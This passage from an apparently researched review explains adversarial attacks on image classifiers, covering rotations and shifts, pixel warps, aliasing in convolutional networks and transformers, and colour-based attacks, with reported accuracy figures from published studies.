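Engstrom and colleagues instead limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to about a tenth of the image's size, then measured how many images an attacker could get misclassified within those limits. They compared several attacks. Gradient ascent starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps that should raise the loss. The worst-of-ten attack tries ten random transformations and keeps the most damaging. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. Black pixels fill any space the moved image leaves empty.

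| Accuracy of a standard network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

These accuracies cover all test images, including those the networks misclassified before any change. Of the images the networks had classified correctly, grid search caused errors on 74% for MNIST, 97% for CIFAR-10 and 59% for ImageNet. The true worst case is at least as bad, because the grid covers only some of the possible changes. On ImageNet, for example, neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart. The networks are a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for the other two datasets, so the figures reflect the technology of the late 2010s.

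Rotations and shifts reduce a classifier's accuracy more together than separately. On MNIST, accuracy was 90% under the worst shift, 71% under the worst rotation and 26% under the worst combination of the two.

Random guessing works because harmful transformations are common for many images. If a fifth of all permitted transformations fool the network on a given image, ten random tries all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If one in twenty does, all ten fail about 60% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few harmful grid points, but that for a significant minority a fifth or more of the grid was harmful. The attacker needs only the network's predictions for ten transformed images, not access to its internals.

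### Why following the gradient fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient ascent left accuracy at about 63%, close to the accuracy under a single random transformation. The attack starts from a random transformation, so its 200 steps barely lowered accuracy further.

To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images over every angle and sideways shift. The plots show many separate peaks, many of them low. Gradient ascent climbs a nearby peak and stays there, even if the loss at the top is too small to change the label and a much higher peak lies a few degrees away. MNIST has fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little guidance. The angles that fool a network on one photograph also tend to form several separate ranges, so a network can misclassify the photograph at a small angle and classify it correctly at a larger one.

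Pixel-wise attacks rarely have this problem. Their loss also has many peaks, but earlier experiments had found that the peaks are similar in height, so it matters little which one the attacker reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that rotations and shifts behave differently because they have few parameters. They also doubt that ManiFool, which follows gradients, gets close to the true smallest transformation, although its results on MNIST were within 9% of Manitest's.

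### Is the network missing part of the picture?

Rotating a photograph pushes its corners out of the frame, and shifting it cuts off a strip. A network might fail only because the attacker has removed information needed to classify the image. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by surrounding every image with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view after any permitted transformation. They trained new networks on the bordered images so that the border was not new at test time.

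With a border added to the images, grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. Without the border, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 31.4%. Lost content therefore cannot be the main cause.

The border does have some influence. In another test, Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty space with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. Networks trained with one kind of filling did significantly worse with the other, while a network trained on a random mix handled both about as well as the specialised ones. An attack that rotates or shifts an image therefore also tests how the network responds to the filling.

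### Moving every pixel separately

A free warp of a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 parameters. Even two options per parameter would give 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations, far too many for grid search, so attacks with free warps have to use gradients.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack of this kind called stAdv. For each pixel of the new image, the flow field gives the position in the original to copy the colour from. That position usually falls between pixels, so the method takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. A neighbour at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b gets the weight (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, a position 0.3 of the way from a dark pixel (brightness 0.2) to the bright pixel on its right (0.8) gets the value 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. A small movement across a sharp edge can therefore change the brightness considerably.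 The weights vary smoothly with position, so the attacker can compute how the loss depends on each displacement.

The attack then looks for the flow field f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ L_flow(f)

L_adv measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen label is below the highest other score, and it reaches zero once the chosen label has the highest score. L_flow adds up how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ, so it is zero when every pixel shifts by the same amount. The constant τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05, balances the two.

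This smoothness penalty discourages sudden breaks less than the squared penalty that Luo and colleagues used for their warps. If the displacement changes by one pixel along a row, L_flow is the same whether the change happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. A squared penalty is 1 for the jump but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the gradual change, so it strongly favours gradual bending.

On MNIST, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of images against each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.6% against a small ResNet and 98.8% against a much larger one. The published rates don't separate out images that the networks already misclassified, but this matters little because all five networks had clean accuracy above 93%. The flow was strongest near the edges of objects, as the derivation for warps predicts.

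### A direct formula for the warp

Xiao and colleagues needed a fairly expensive general-purpose optimiser. *ADef*, which repeats a linear approximation until the label changes, has a formula for each step. Let f now stand for the score of a rival label minus the score of the correct one, so that f is negative at the start. Let D be the gradient of f with respect to all the displacements. To first order, a flow field v changes the gap to f + Dᵀv, and the shortest v that closes it is

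v = −f D / ‖D‖²

This field is rough, because every pixel follows its own gradient. The algorithm therefore blurs it with a Gaussian filter S:

v = −f S²D / ‖SD‖²

The filter appears twice in the numerator because DᵀS²D equals ‖SD‖², so the blurred field closes the gap exactly in the linear approximation. The result is a smoothed gradient, as in Luo and colleagues' method. About four repetitions were enough on ImageNet.

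With a light blur, the attack fooled the ImageNet networks Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 on 98.9% and 99.8% of the images each had classified correctly. An attack counted as successful only if it moved no pixel by more than three pixels in total. Pixel values changed far more than most pixel-wise attacks allow. The largest change in each image averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a common l∞ limit for ImageNet is 2/255, or about 0.008.

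Requiring smoother warps made the attack weaker, as the results for Inception-v3 show:

| Blur width (standard deviation, pixels) | Success rate | Average largest displacement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.7% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.5% | 1.17 |

The near-perfect success rates thus depend on letting neighbouring pixels move quite differently from each other. Warps with the widest blur still fooled the network on two-thirds of images. *ADef* notes that the three-pixel limit may be too strict for these smooth warps, since larger ones can still be hard to see.

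### Why gradients work again

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, replaced the smoothness penalty with a limit on how far each pixel can move. With a limit of 0.3 pixels, 20 gradient steps reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. They contrast this with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that gradients are unreliable for spatial attacks.

The two results are compatible because the attackers control very different numbers of parameters. Free warps can imitate almost any small pixel change outside flat areas, so Zhang and Wang's attack resembles a pixel-wise attack that allows larger changes near edges. It probably benefits from the same arrangement of peaks that helps gradient search in pixel-wise attacks. An attacker who controls only one angle and two shifts lacks this freedom. Gradients are therefore a reasonable tool for free warps but a poor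 way to show that a network can withstand rotations.

### Can people see the warps?

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants a photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped version in 47% of 2,740 trials, whereas guessing would give 50%. A three-point gap is unlikely to be chance over so many trials, so people could probably tell the images apart slightly better than by guessing.

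The photographs in this study were about 300 pixels wide, but stAdv's success rates come from images 28 and 32 pixels wide, where a shift of the same fraction of a pixel is larger relative to the picture. The study therefore supports the claim that warps of ordinary photographs can be nearly invisible, but it doesn't show that the warps behind stAdv's success rates are.

### Why a one-pixel shift matters

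Shifting an image can fool convolutional networks because they don't truly ignore position, despite their reputation for doing so. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shrank ImageNet photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel. In some of their tests, the network's top-ranked label changed almost 30% of the time. With ordinary crops of full-sized photographs, the figure was between 5% and 14% for the networks VGG16 and ResNet-50. These figures come from random testing, not from a search for the worst shift.

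Convolutional networks have a reputation for being invariant to shifts because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. When the object moves, the filter's response moves with it, and if the network then averages the responses over all positions, the result is the same wherever the object is. But to save computation, most networks also subsample, keeping only every second response, for example. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples so often that its last grid keeps one position in 60 in each direction, so exact invariance can be expected for only one shift in 60², or 3,600.

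Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling, a common layer, splits a row of values into pairs and keeps the larger value of each, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts right by one position and the last value moves to the front, every pair contains a 1 and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average output rises from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern has only shifted.

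In signal processing, this problem is called aliasing. A grid of samples captures a pattern faithfully only if it has at least two samples for each cycle of the finest detail. With fewer samples, fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern, which is why wheels in films sometimes appear to turn backwards. The usual remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it. Zhang takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, blurs the result and then discards every second value. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which both average 0.75.

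Aliasing may also explain some of the low peaks where gradient ascent gets stuck. Zhang's plots show that the probability of the correct label rises and falls repeatedly as an image shifts sideways, so the loss has many peaks.

### Photographers and training data

ImageNet networks train on randomly placed crops of each photograph, so they could in principle learn to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss explain that they learn this only in part because photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can do very well in training by handling small shifts of such pictures, without ever learning to recognise a small dog in a corner.

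To test this, Azulay and Weiss scored photographs by how closely they resembled their ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even though the crops were made the same way as in training. The pattern was much the same in all three networks tested. It also fits the earlier result for shrunken photographs, which look unlike anything in the training set.

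### How much does blurring help?

Zhang measured how often ResNet-50 gave the same label to two random shifts of one ImageNet photograph. Adding blur raised that rate by up to 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Blur also raised accuracy on unaltered images by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

Azulay and Weiss later tested these networks themselves and found a smaller benefit. A one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for shrunken photographs, and up to 20% for the least typical ones. Blurring removes fine detail before a layer subsamples, but the next non-linear operation can put some back. In their example, an isolated spike gives 0, 4, 4, 0 after blurring and subsampling, and a spike one position to the left gives 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, but if the next step passes on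 only values above 5, the first signal disappears and the 6 in the second remains.

A network that never subsamples avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 that was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate, at roughly 80%, as a similar network with subsampling. This approach takes too much computation for large images.

### Newer networks

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, start by cutting the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. This is a coarse form of subsampling, and shifting the image by one pixel changes the content of every patch.

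Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how newer networks respond to realistic shifts. They cropped each image from a slightly larger photograph, so moving the crop brought in a strip of real scenery on one side, as turning a camera does. Besides ResNet-50, the table includes ConvNeXt-L (a modern convolutional network), DINOv2 (a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images) and AFC (a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing).

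| Images whose label changed | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

These figures count any change in the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The newer networks are about twice as stable as ResNet-50, but an attacker who can choose the shift still changes a substantial share of their predictions. OpenCLIP, which was trained on images and text together, did slightly worse than ResNet-50. AFC guarantees the same prediction under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. This guarantee does not hold when new scenery comes into view, and at nine pixels AFC's advantage over ConvNeXt-L is small.

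The networks' internal representations of images were less stable than the labels they assigned. Shifman and Weiss used each image's representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the closest match for about 38% of images. This is a demanding test because two pictures can be almost equally similar to the original, but it matters for systems that use the representations directly.

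Average accuracy can hide these failures. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) finds that modern networks lose little accuracy when images shift, although they lose more when images change in scale. A shift can still make a network misclassify some images it had classified correctly, because the average also counts images that go from wrong to right. Averaging over one shift at a time also doesn't find the worst shift for each image.

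Some researchers have also tried to remove aliasing from transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) notes that an earlier approach guarantees the same answer for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, but not for shifts by a fraction of a pixel or for ordinary, non-cyclic shifts. The paper's design enlarges the grid of values before a non-linear operation and shrinks it afterwards, so the fine detail the operation creates is less likely to cause aliasing.

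Work from 2026 still finds aliasing in convolutional networks. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), VGG-type networks remain sensitive to shifts even after averaging over all positions. This sensitivity is periodic, with accuracy recovering whenever the shift is a multiple of the pooling size, as the example with eight values would suggest. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) also concludes that training on shifted images helps with small shifts but does not make networks truly invariant.

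Transformers also have a source of position dependence that blurring cannot remove. They need an explicit signal for where each patch lies, and this signal can leak into the description of the image. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used microscope images with no preferred direction and found that they could predict a patch's location well from DINOv2's description of it alone. Some values in the description rose steadily across the image whatever it showed. The newer DINOv3 had the same bias, while transformers trained on labels or captions had much less. Pawlowsky and colleagues did not test whether the bias changes the predicted label, so its contribution to successful attacks is unknown.

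## Can changing colours alone fool a classifier?

Recolouring can fool a standard classifier even when the attacker applies one simple rule to the whole picture. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) reports that changing each CIFAR-10 image's hue and saturation to mislead the network cut its accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The success of these attacks doesn't prove that classifiers depend on colour, because most of them also change brightness, and a network trained on greyscale images fails almost as badly.

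### Two numbers and a thousand tries

Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is how colourful the pixel is, and value is the largest of its red, green and blue levels. The attacker adds the same number to every pixel's hue and a second number to every pixel's saturation, leaving the value unchanged. Hues that pass the end of the scale wrap around the wheel, and saturations are limited to between 0 and 1.

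The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts and stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. The hue shift can take any value on every try. The saturation shift on try i, counting from zero, lies between −i/1000 and i/1000, so the first try changes only the hue, and later tries may turn the picture almost grey or make it garish. Starting with small saturation shifts favours images whose saturation changes little.

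The first recolouring fooled the network, a VGG16, on slightly more than 14% of images, so most of the errors come from searching for colours that fool it rather than from the average effect of a new colour. When the attacker had to force a particular wrong label, the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong labels per image.

Hosseini and Poovendran justify such large colour changes by pointing out that people identify objects more by shape than by colour. Laidlaw and Feizi object that the results include images with green skies and purple grass, which few viewers would take for ordinary photographs.

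The attack also keeps brightness fixed only in the sense that each colour's value stays the same. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but a common greyscale conversion weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which makes yellow a light grey of 0.886 and blue a dark grey of 0.114. Rotating the hue by half a circle swaps the two colours, so a hue shift can rearrange the light and dark areas of a picture.

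### One matrix for the whole image

Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, give the attacker twelve numbers. Each pixel p, a list of its red, green and blue values, becomes

p′ = Ap + b

where A is a 3 by 3 matrix and b a list of three offsets. Equal offsets brighten the picture, and multiplying all three channels by the same factor changes its contrast. The other entries of A mix the channels, for example by adding some of the red to the blue.

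To search this family, they apply projected gradient descent to the matrix M = [A b] instead of the pixels:

M ← M + δ · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to M, and δ is the step size. After each step they clip every entry to within ε of the matrix that leaves the image unchanged. A small ε can still allow a large change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25, which they used to generate training images, can turn white into black, because each channel of a white pixel can fall to 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. They therefore also offer a version that limits the visible change using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

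Applying a single matrix to every pixel often changed the image too much. With a slower optimiser designed to produce high-quality images, Chen and colleagues reached an average SSIM of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.63 on photographs of house numbers. They then grouped the pixels by their nearest colour from a fixed list and gave each group its own matrix. Eight groups raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.84, and sixteen barely improved them further. Using fewer groups makes the attack more structured, while giving every pixel its own group would make it an ordinary pixel-wise perturbation. These scores measure the quality of images that fool the network, and Chen and colleagues give no success rate for colour changes alone.

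### The curves in a photo editor

Photo editors let users adjust colours with a curve that maps each input level to an output level. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, let the attacker bend such a curve. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and let the curve rise by θₖ over the kth piece. An input x in that piece becomes

F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) θₖ

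The rises must add up to 1 and cannot be negative, so the curve never reverses the order of two levels. If every θ equals 1/K, the image does not change. Suppose K is 4 and the rises are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. An input of 0.3 lies a fifth of the way through the second piece, so it becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18. This curve darkens the shadows, brightens the highlights and stretches the middle tones.

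The attack adjusts the rises by following the gradient of the loss, with a penalty for moving them away from 1/K. With 64 pieces, it fooled five ImageNet networks on 93.2% to 99.9% of 1,000 images, with the lowest rate on Inception-V3.

Random search did much worse than the gradient attack with the same curves, and adding pieces to the curves weakened random search further while strengthening the gradient attack. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite for rotations and shifts, where a few random tries beat 200 gradient steps. The number of parameters probably explains much of the difference, as it does for free warps. These curves have 64 parameters, compared with three for a rotation and shift.

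*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) presents a later version of the attack that replaces the penalty with a firm limit on how much steeper one piece of the curve can be than another, for example 16 times. It fooled Inception-V3 on 88.7% of images. The paper also tests two popular Instagram filters, Nashville and Toaster, which lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8% respectively. Optimising the colour changes both to match those styles and to fool the network lowered accuracy to 8.7% and 8.5%. A network can therefore classify most filtered images correctly and still fail on most adversarial images that look much like them.

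### ReColorAdv: one map for every colour

A curve treats each channel separately, so it cannot change reds without also changing every other colour that contains some red. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, can change reds alone because it uses one function f that takes a whole colour and returns a new one. It applies f to every pixel.

To make f flexible, the attack uses a three-dimensional lattice of points in the space of all colours, and the attacker chooses an output colour for each point. A pixel's colour usually falls inside a small box with lattice points at its eight corners. Trilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the outputs at those corners. The weights work as in stAdv's average of four neighbouring pixels, with a third factor for the third dimension. For a colour a quarter of the way along one side of the box and halfway along the other two, each of the four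 nearest corners has a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.19. Similar colours share corners, so they change in similar ways.

The attacker minimises

L_adv(f, x) + λ L_smooth(f)

L_adv falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer. L_smooth compares the colour shift at each lattice point g with the shift at each neighbouring point h, and adds up the differences:

L_smooth = Σ ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖

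This is the penalty that Xiao and colleagues used for warps, applied to neighbouring colours instead of neighbouring pixels. It is large when, for example, one shade of green turns red and the next turns blue. Laidlaw and Feizi set λ to 0.05. They also limit how far each lattice colour can move along each dimension, and because interpolation averages these movements, the limit holds for every pixel.

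### Why CIELUV?

Two pairs of colours can be the same distance apart in RGB, yet the difference can be obvious in one pair and invisible in the other. RGB also has no separate number for brightness. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore prefer CIELUV, a colour space with one coordinate for brightness (L) and two for colour (U and V), in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. In their example, the RGB attack left bright green patches on the image and the CIELUV attack did not.

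CIELUV also let them use a coarser lattice for brightness, with 16 levels rather than the 32 used for each colour coordinate. With more brightness levels, the attack sometimes gave light and dark parts of one object unrelated colours, such as green highlights and purple shadows on a white car.

The paper is inconsistent about how large a change it permits. It sets the limit to 0.06 after rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, and says this allows a change of 6 units in L but only 3 in U and V, because people notice changes of colour more. But its formula divides L by 100 and the other two by 200, so 0.06 corresponds to 12 units of U and V. If the experiments followed the formula, colour could change more than brightness, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

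After 300 gradient steps, the attack lowered the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0% in CIELUV and 5.9% in RGB. Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CIELUV makes the attack stronger, but the two versions have different limits, so the gap may not be due to the colour space alone. In a shorter test, accuracy fell to 4.4% with CIELUV, 2.6% with YPbPr, a format for video signals, and 2.1% with an approximation of hue, saturation and value, even though the last two match perception less well. A better reason to choose CIELUV is that its images look more natural.

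### How restrictive is a single map?

The CIELUV lattice has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points with three coordinates each, so the attacker chooses 49,152 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. The rule that equal colours stay equal restricts the attacker only when pixels have the same or very similar colours. In a small photograph with hundreds of distinct colours, the recolouring function f could in principle change many pixels almost independently. A 224 by 224 image, by contrast, has 150,528 values, about three times as many as the lattice has parameters.

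On small images, the limit and the smoothness penalty are therefore the main restrictions on recolouring. Suppose the attacker moves one lattice point by the full 0.06 along one coordinate while its six neighbours stay fixed. The sum counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 0.05 × 12 × 0.06 = 0.036. Doing this at 1,000 separate points adds 36 to the total loss, so it helps the attacker only if it lowers L_adv by more than 36. L_adv is a difference between two of the network's scores, so the penalty discourages recolourings that move points largely independently.

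The attack doesn't seem to need all its parameters. In another test, Laidlaw and Feizi gave each coordinate its own function, so the new red level, for example, depended only on the old one. The parameter counts below assume they kept the same number of levels.

| Colour space | Map | Free numbers | Accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIELUV | Joint | 49,152 | 4.4% |
| CIELUV | Separate | 80 | 8.4% |
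| RGB | Joint | 46,875 | 8.2% |
| RGB | Separate | 75 | 9.3% |

Removing more than 99% of the parameters let only 4 more images in 100 withstand the attack in CIELUV, and about 1 more in 100 in RGB. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack needs only two parameters, though it allows far larger changes. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to a colour attack's strength.

### ColorFool: different rules for people, plants, water and sky

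A single map can't account for the fact that a wall can plausibly be any colour but a face can't. *ColorFool*, by Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, first runs a segmentation network, which divides the image into regions and labels what each one shows. It then shifts each region's colours separately in Lab, another colour space designed to match perception. In Lab, L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b runs from blue to yellow. The attack never changes L.

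The permitted shifts depend on the region:

| Region | Permitted colours |
|---|---|
| People | No change |
| Vegetation | Between green and yellow |
| Water and sky | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | Any shift of a and b |

Every pixel in a region receives the same shift, so the attacker chooses only two numbers per region. But two pixels of the same colour can end up with different colours if they lie in different regions, which cannot happen in ReColorAdv. The search picks random shifts from the permitted ranges, scales them down in the early tries and stops when the label changes. It needs only the network's predictions, not its gradients.

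Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 ImageNet images, three from each class. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Each row below shows the network used in the search, and each column shows a network that classified the resulting images.

| Images made against | Fooled ResNet-50 | Fooled ResNet-18 | Fooled AlexNet |
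|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.3% | 93.4% | 54.3% |
| AlexNet | 11.4% | 14.7% | 99.5% |

The rules for keeping colours natural reduced success against ResNet-50 only slightly, from 94.8% without them. The images transferred unevenly to networks that the search never queried. Those made against the strong ResNet-50 fooled the weak AlexNet far more often than those made against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50. For comparison, a standard iterative pixel-wise attack on ResNet-50 transferred to ResNet-18 on 12.3% of images and to AlexNet on 8.7%.

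Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that random colours transfer well because they don't exploit the details of one network. The size of the change may matter as much, since many networks may do badly on a strongly recoloured photograph. AlexNet classified only 51.7% of the images correctly even before they were altered. Testing unselected random recolourings of the same size would show how much of the transfer is due to the search.

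ColorFool's images also usually still fool the classifier after filtering that often undoes pixel-wise attacks. The filters reduce the number of colour levels, replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood or apply JPEG compression. After any of them, ColorFool's success rate stayed above 60% for every dataset and network. For two of the pixel-wise attacks, the filters restored the original class of around 70% of the images. Such filters remove fine detail, and a colour shift across a whole region contains very little of it.

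For the same reason, the images are hard to detect. One detector flags an image if filtering it changes the network's output by more than a threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images. On photographs of scenes, it missed 75% of ColorFool's images against ResNet-50, but 1% to 19% of those from four pixel-wise attacks.

ColorFool did less well in later tests by Zhao and colleagues. It fooled Inception-V3 on only 60.2% of images with 500 tries, against 90.0% for ReColorAdv. Online workers who were asked which of two altered images they would rather share on social media chose ReColorAdv's over ColorFool's about 70% of the time. The researchers noticed that ColorFool's images had unrealistic colours on objects without a special rule, and visible seams where the segmentation was wrong. An automatic quality score had nevertheless rated these images as highly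 as the originals.

Natural Color Fool, a newer attack, colours each region according to a distribution taken from real photographs. Despite these realistic colour statistics, it was one of the three colour attacks that Fazlija and colleagues found noticeable, along with hue and saturation shifts and a method based on a colourisation network.

### Do classifiers rely on colour?

Removing colour from the input did not protect a classifier from ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 that converts every image to greyscale before classifying it. The attack reduced its accuracy from 88.3% on clean images to 4.1%. The attacker recolours the image before the conversion, so only the resulting changes in brightness reach the network. This still leaves considerable freedom, because a red and a green that would have become the same grey can be recoloured to become different greys. Remapping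 the grey levels after conversion could not separate them.

*ALA* (2022) fools networks by changing only the lightness of an image. It first adjusts lightness with a curve that keeps lighter pixels lighter than darker ones, which gave a success rate about 10% below that of comparable attacks. The paper attributes the gap mainly to this restriction and then drops it, arguing that people are not very sensitive to lightness when they have no original to compare.

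Greyscale conversion weakens colour attacks that were not designed for it. Zhao and colleagues took images that fooled ResNet-50, converted them to grey and counted how many still fooled it. The four colour attacks lost more of their effect under greyscale conversion than under the other filters. ReColorAdv lost the least of the four, probably because it changes brightness more than colour. These results are consistent with the failure of Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale network, because that attacker knew about the conversion and could optimise for it.

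ColorFool gives better evidence that colour itself matters, because it doesn't change lightness. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) also gives better evidence, because its attack slightly warps the colour layer of an image but not the brightness layer. The paper reports that the altered images are often indistinguishable from the originals. It acknowledges that converting images to greyscale could defend against the attack, but would somewhat reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

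Colour seems to add only a few percentage points to a classifier's normal accuracy, yet a network that has learned to use it can be badly misled by colour changes. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale network was 3.9 points less accurate than their colour one. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on images with random hue and saturation shifts, which make colour a much less useful clue. Its accuracy on clean images was 3.7 points lower than the ordinary network's, but it kept 69.1% accuracy under their attack, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary network.

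Some wrong answers suggest which colours mislead a classifier. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* describes a green tint that pushes images towards "golf cart", a class whose photographs usually contain a lot of grass. But a picture chosen because it fools a network gives little evidence of how the network handles ordinary ones. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) similarly argues that images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another show which clue a network follows when the two disagree, but not how much recognition normally depends on each.

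Researchers can measure that dependence more directly by weakening one kind of information and recording how much performance drops. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) does this for shape, texture and colour. Networks for everyday photographs depended mostly on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour. The method cannot completely remove one kind of information without affecting the others, so the results show only relative dependence. They suggest that the effect of a recolouring attack on ImageNet may not carry over to medical images.

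Colour and shape are also hard to separate inside a network. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read an object's usual colour from the internal representations of five vision networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. The classifiers still performed well above chance when the networks saw only greyscale images, even if the object had been given an unusual colour before the conversion. The object's texture, material and pattern of light and dark still carry information about its usual colour.

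## How much fooling power does the restriction cost?

Restricting an attack to a random subspace weakens it by a predictable amount. If the subspace has 1% of the image's dimensions, the attacker needs a change with about ten times the l₂ norm to fool the same share of images. A rotation or a simple recolouring has far fewer parameters than that subspace has dimensions, but still fools many classifiers, probably in large part because attackers allow it to change the pixels much more.

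### A linear classifier and a random subspace

A linear classifier with two labels computes a score f(x) = wᵀx + b and picks the label from its sign. The gradient of the score is w for every image. To change the label, the attacker has to move the score by at least |f(x)|.

Suppose the attacker may change only d of the n pixel values, chosen at random, and let w_V be the d matching entries of w. Under an l_p limit of ε, the largest change in the score is ε‖w_V‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An l₂ limit gives q = 2. An l∞ limit gives q = 1, so the norm is the sum of the absolute values of those entries.

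The qth power of ‖w_V‖_q adds up |wᵢ|^q over the d selected entries, so on average it is d/n of the sum over all n entries. Taking the qth root, ‖w_V‖_q is roughly (d/n)^{1/q}‖w‖_q. The attack therefore succeeds when

|f(x)| ≤ ε (d/n)^{1/q} ‖w‖_q

For a given classifier and set of images, the success rate depends on ε and d only through the product ε(d/n)^{1/q}. To succeed as often as an attacker who can use every dimension, an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs a limit 10 times as large under l₂, or 100 times as large under l∞. Under an l₂ limit, the rule also holds for randomly oriented subspaces that mix all the pixels, because Euclidean length does not depend on the choice of axes.

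### Does the rule hold for real networks?

Godfrey and colleagues tested this rule with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. They drew a new random subspace for every image and ran projected gradient descent inside it. They then plotted the success rate against ε for each value of d. The curves differed widely, but multiplying ε by d/n for l∞ limits, or by √(d/n) for l₂ limits, made them nearly coincide. The rule held less well for l₁ limits, which cap the sum of the absolute changes. The success rates include images that the networks misclassified before the attack.

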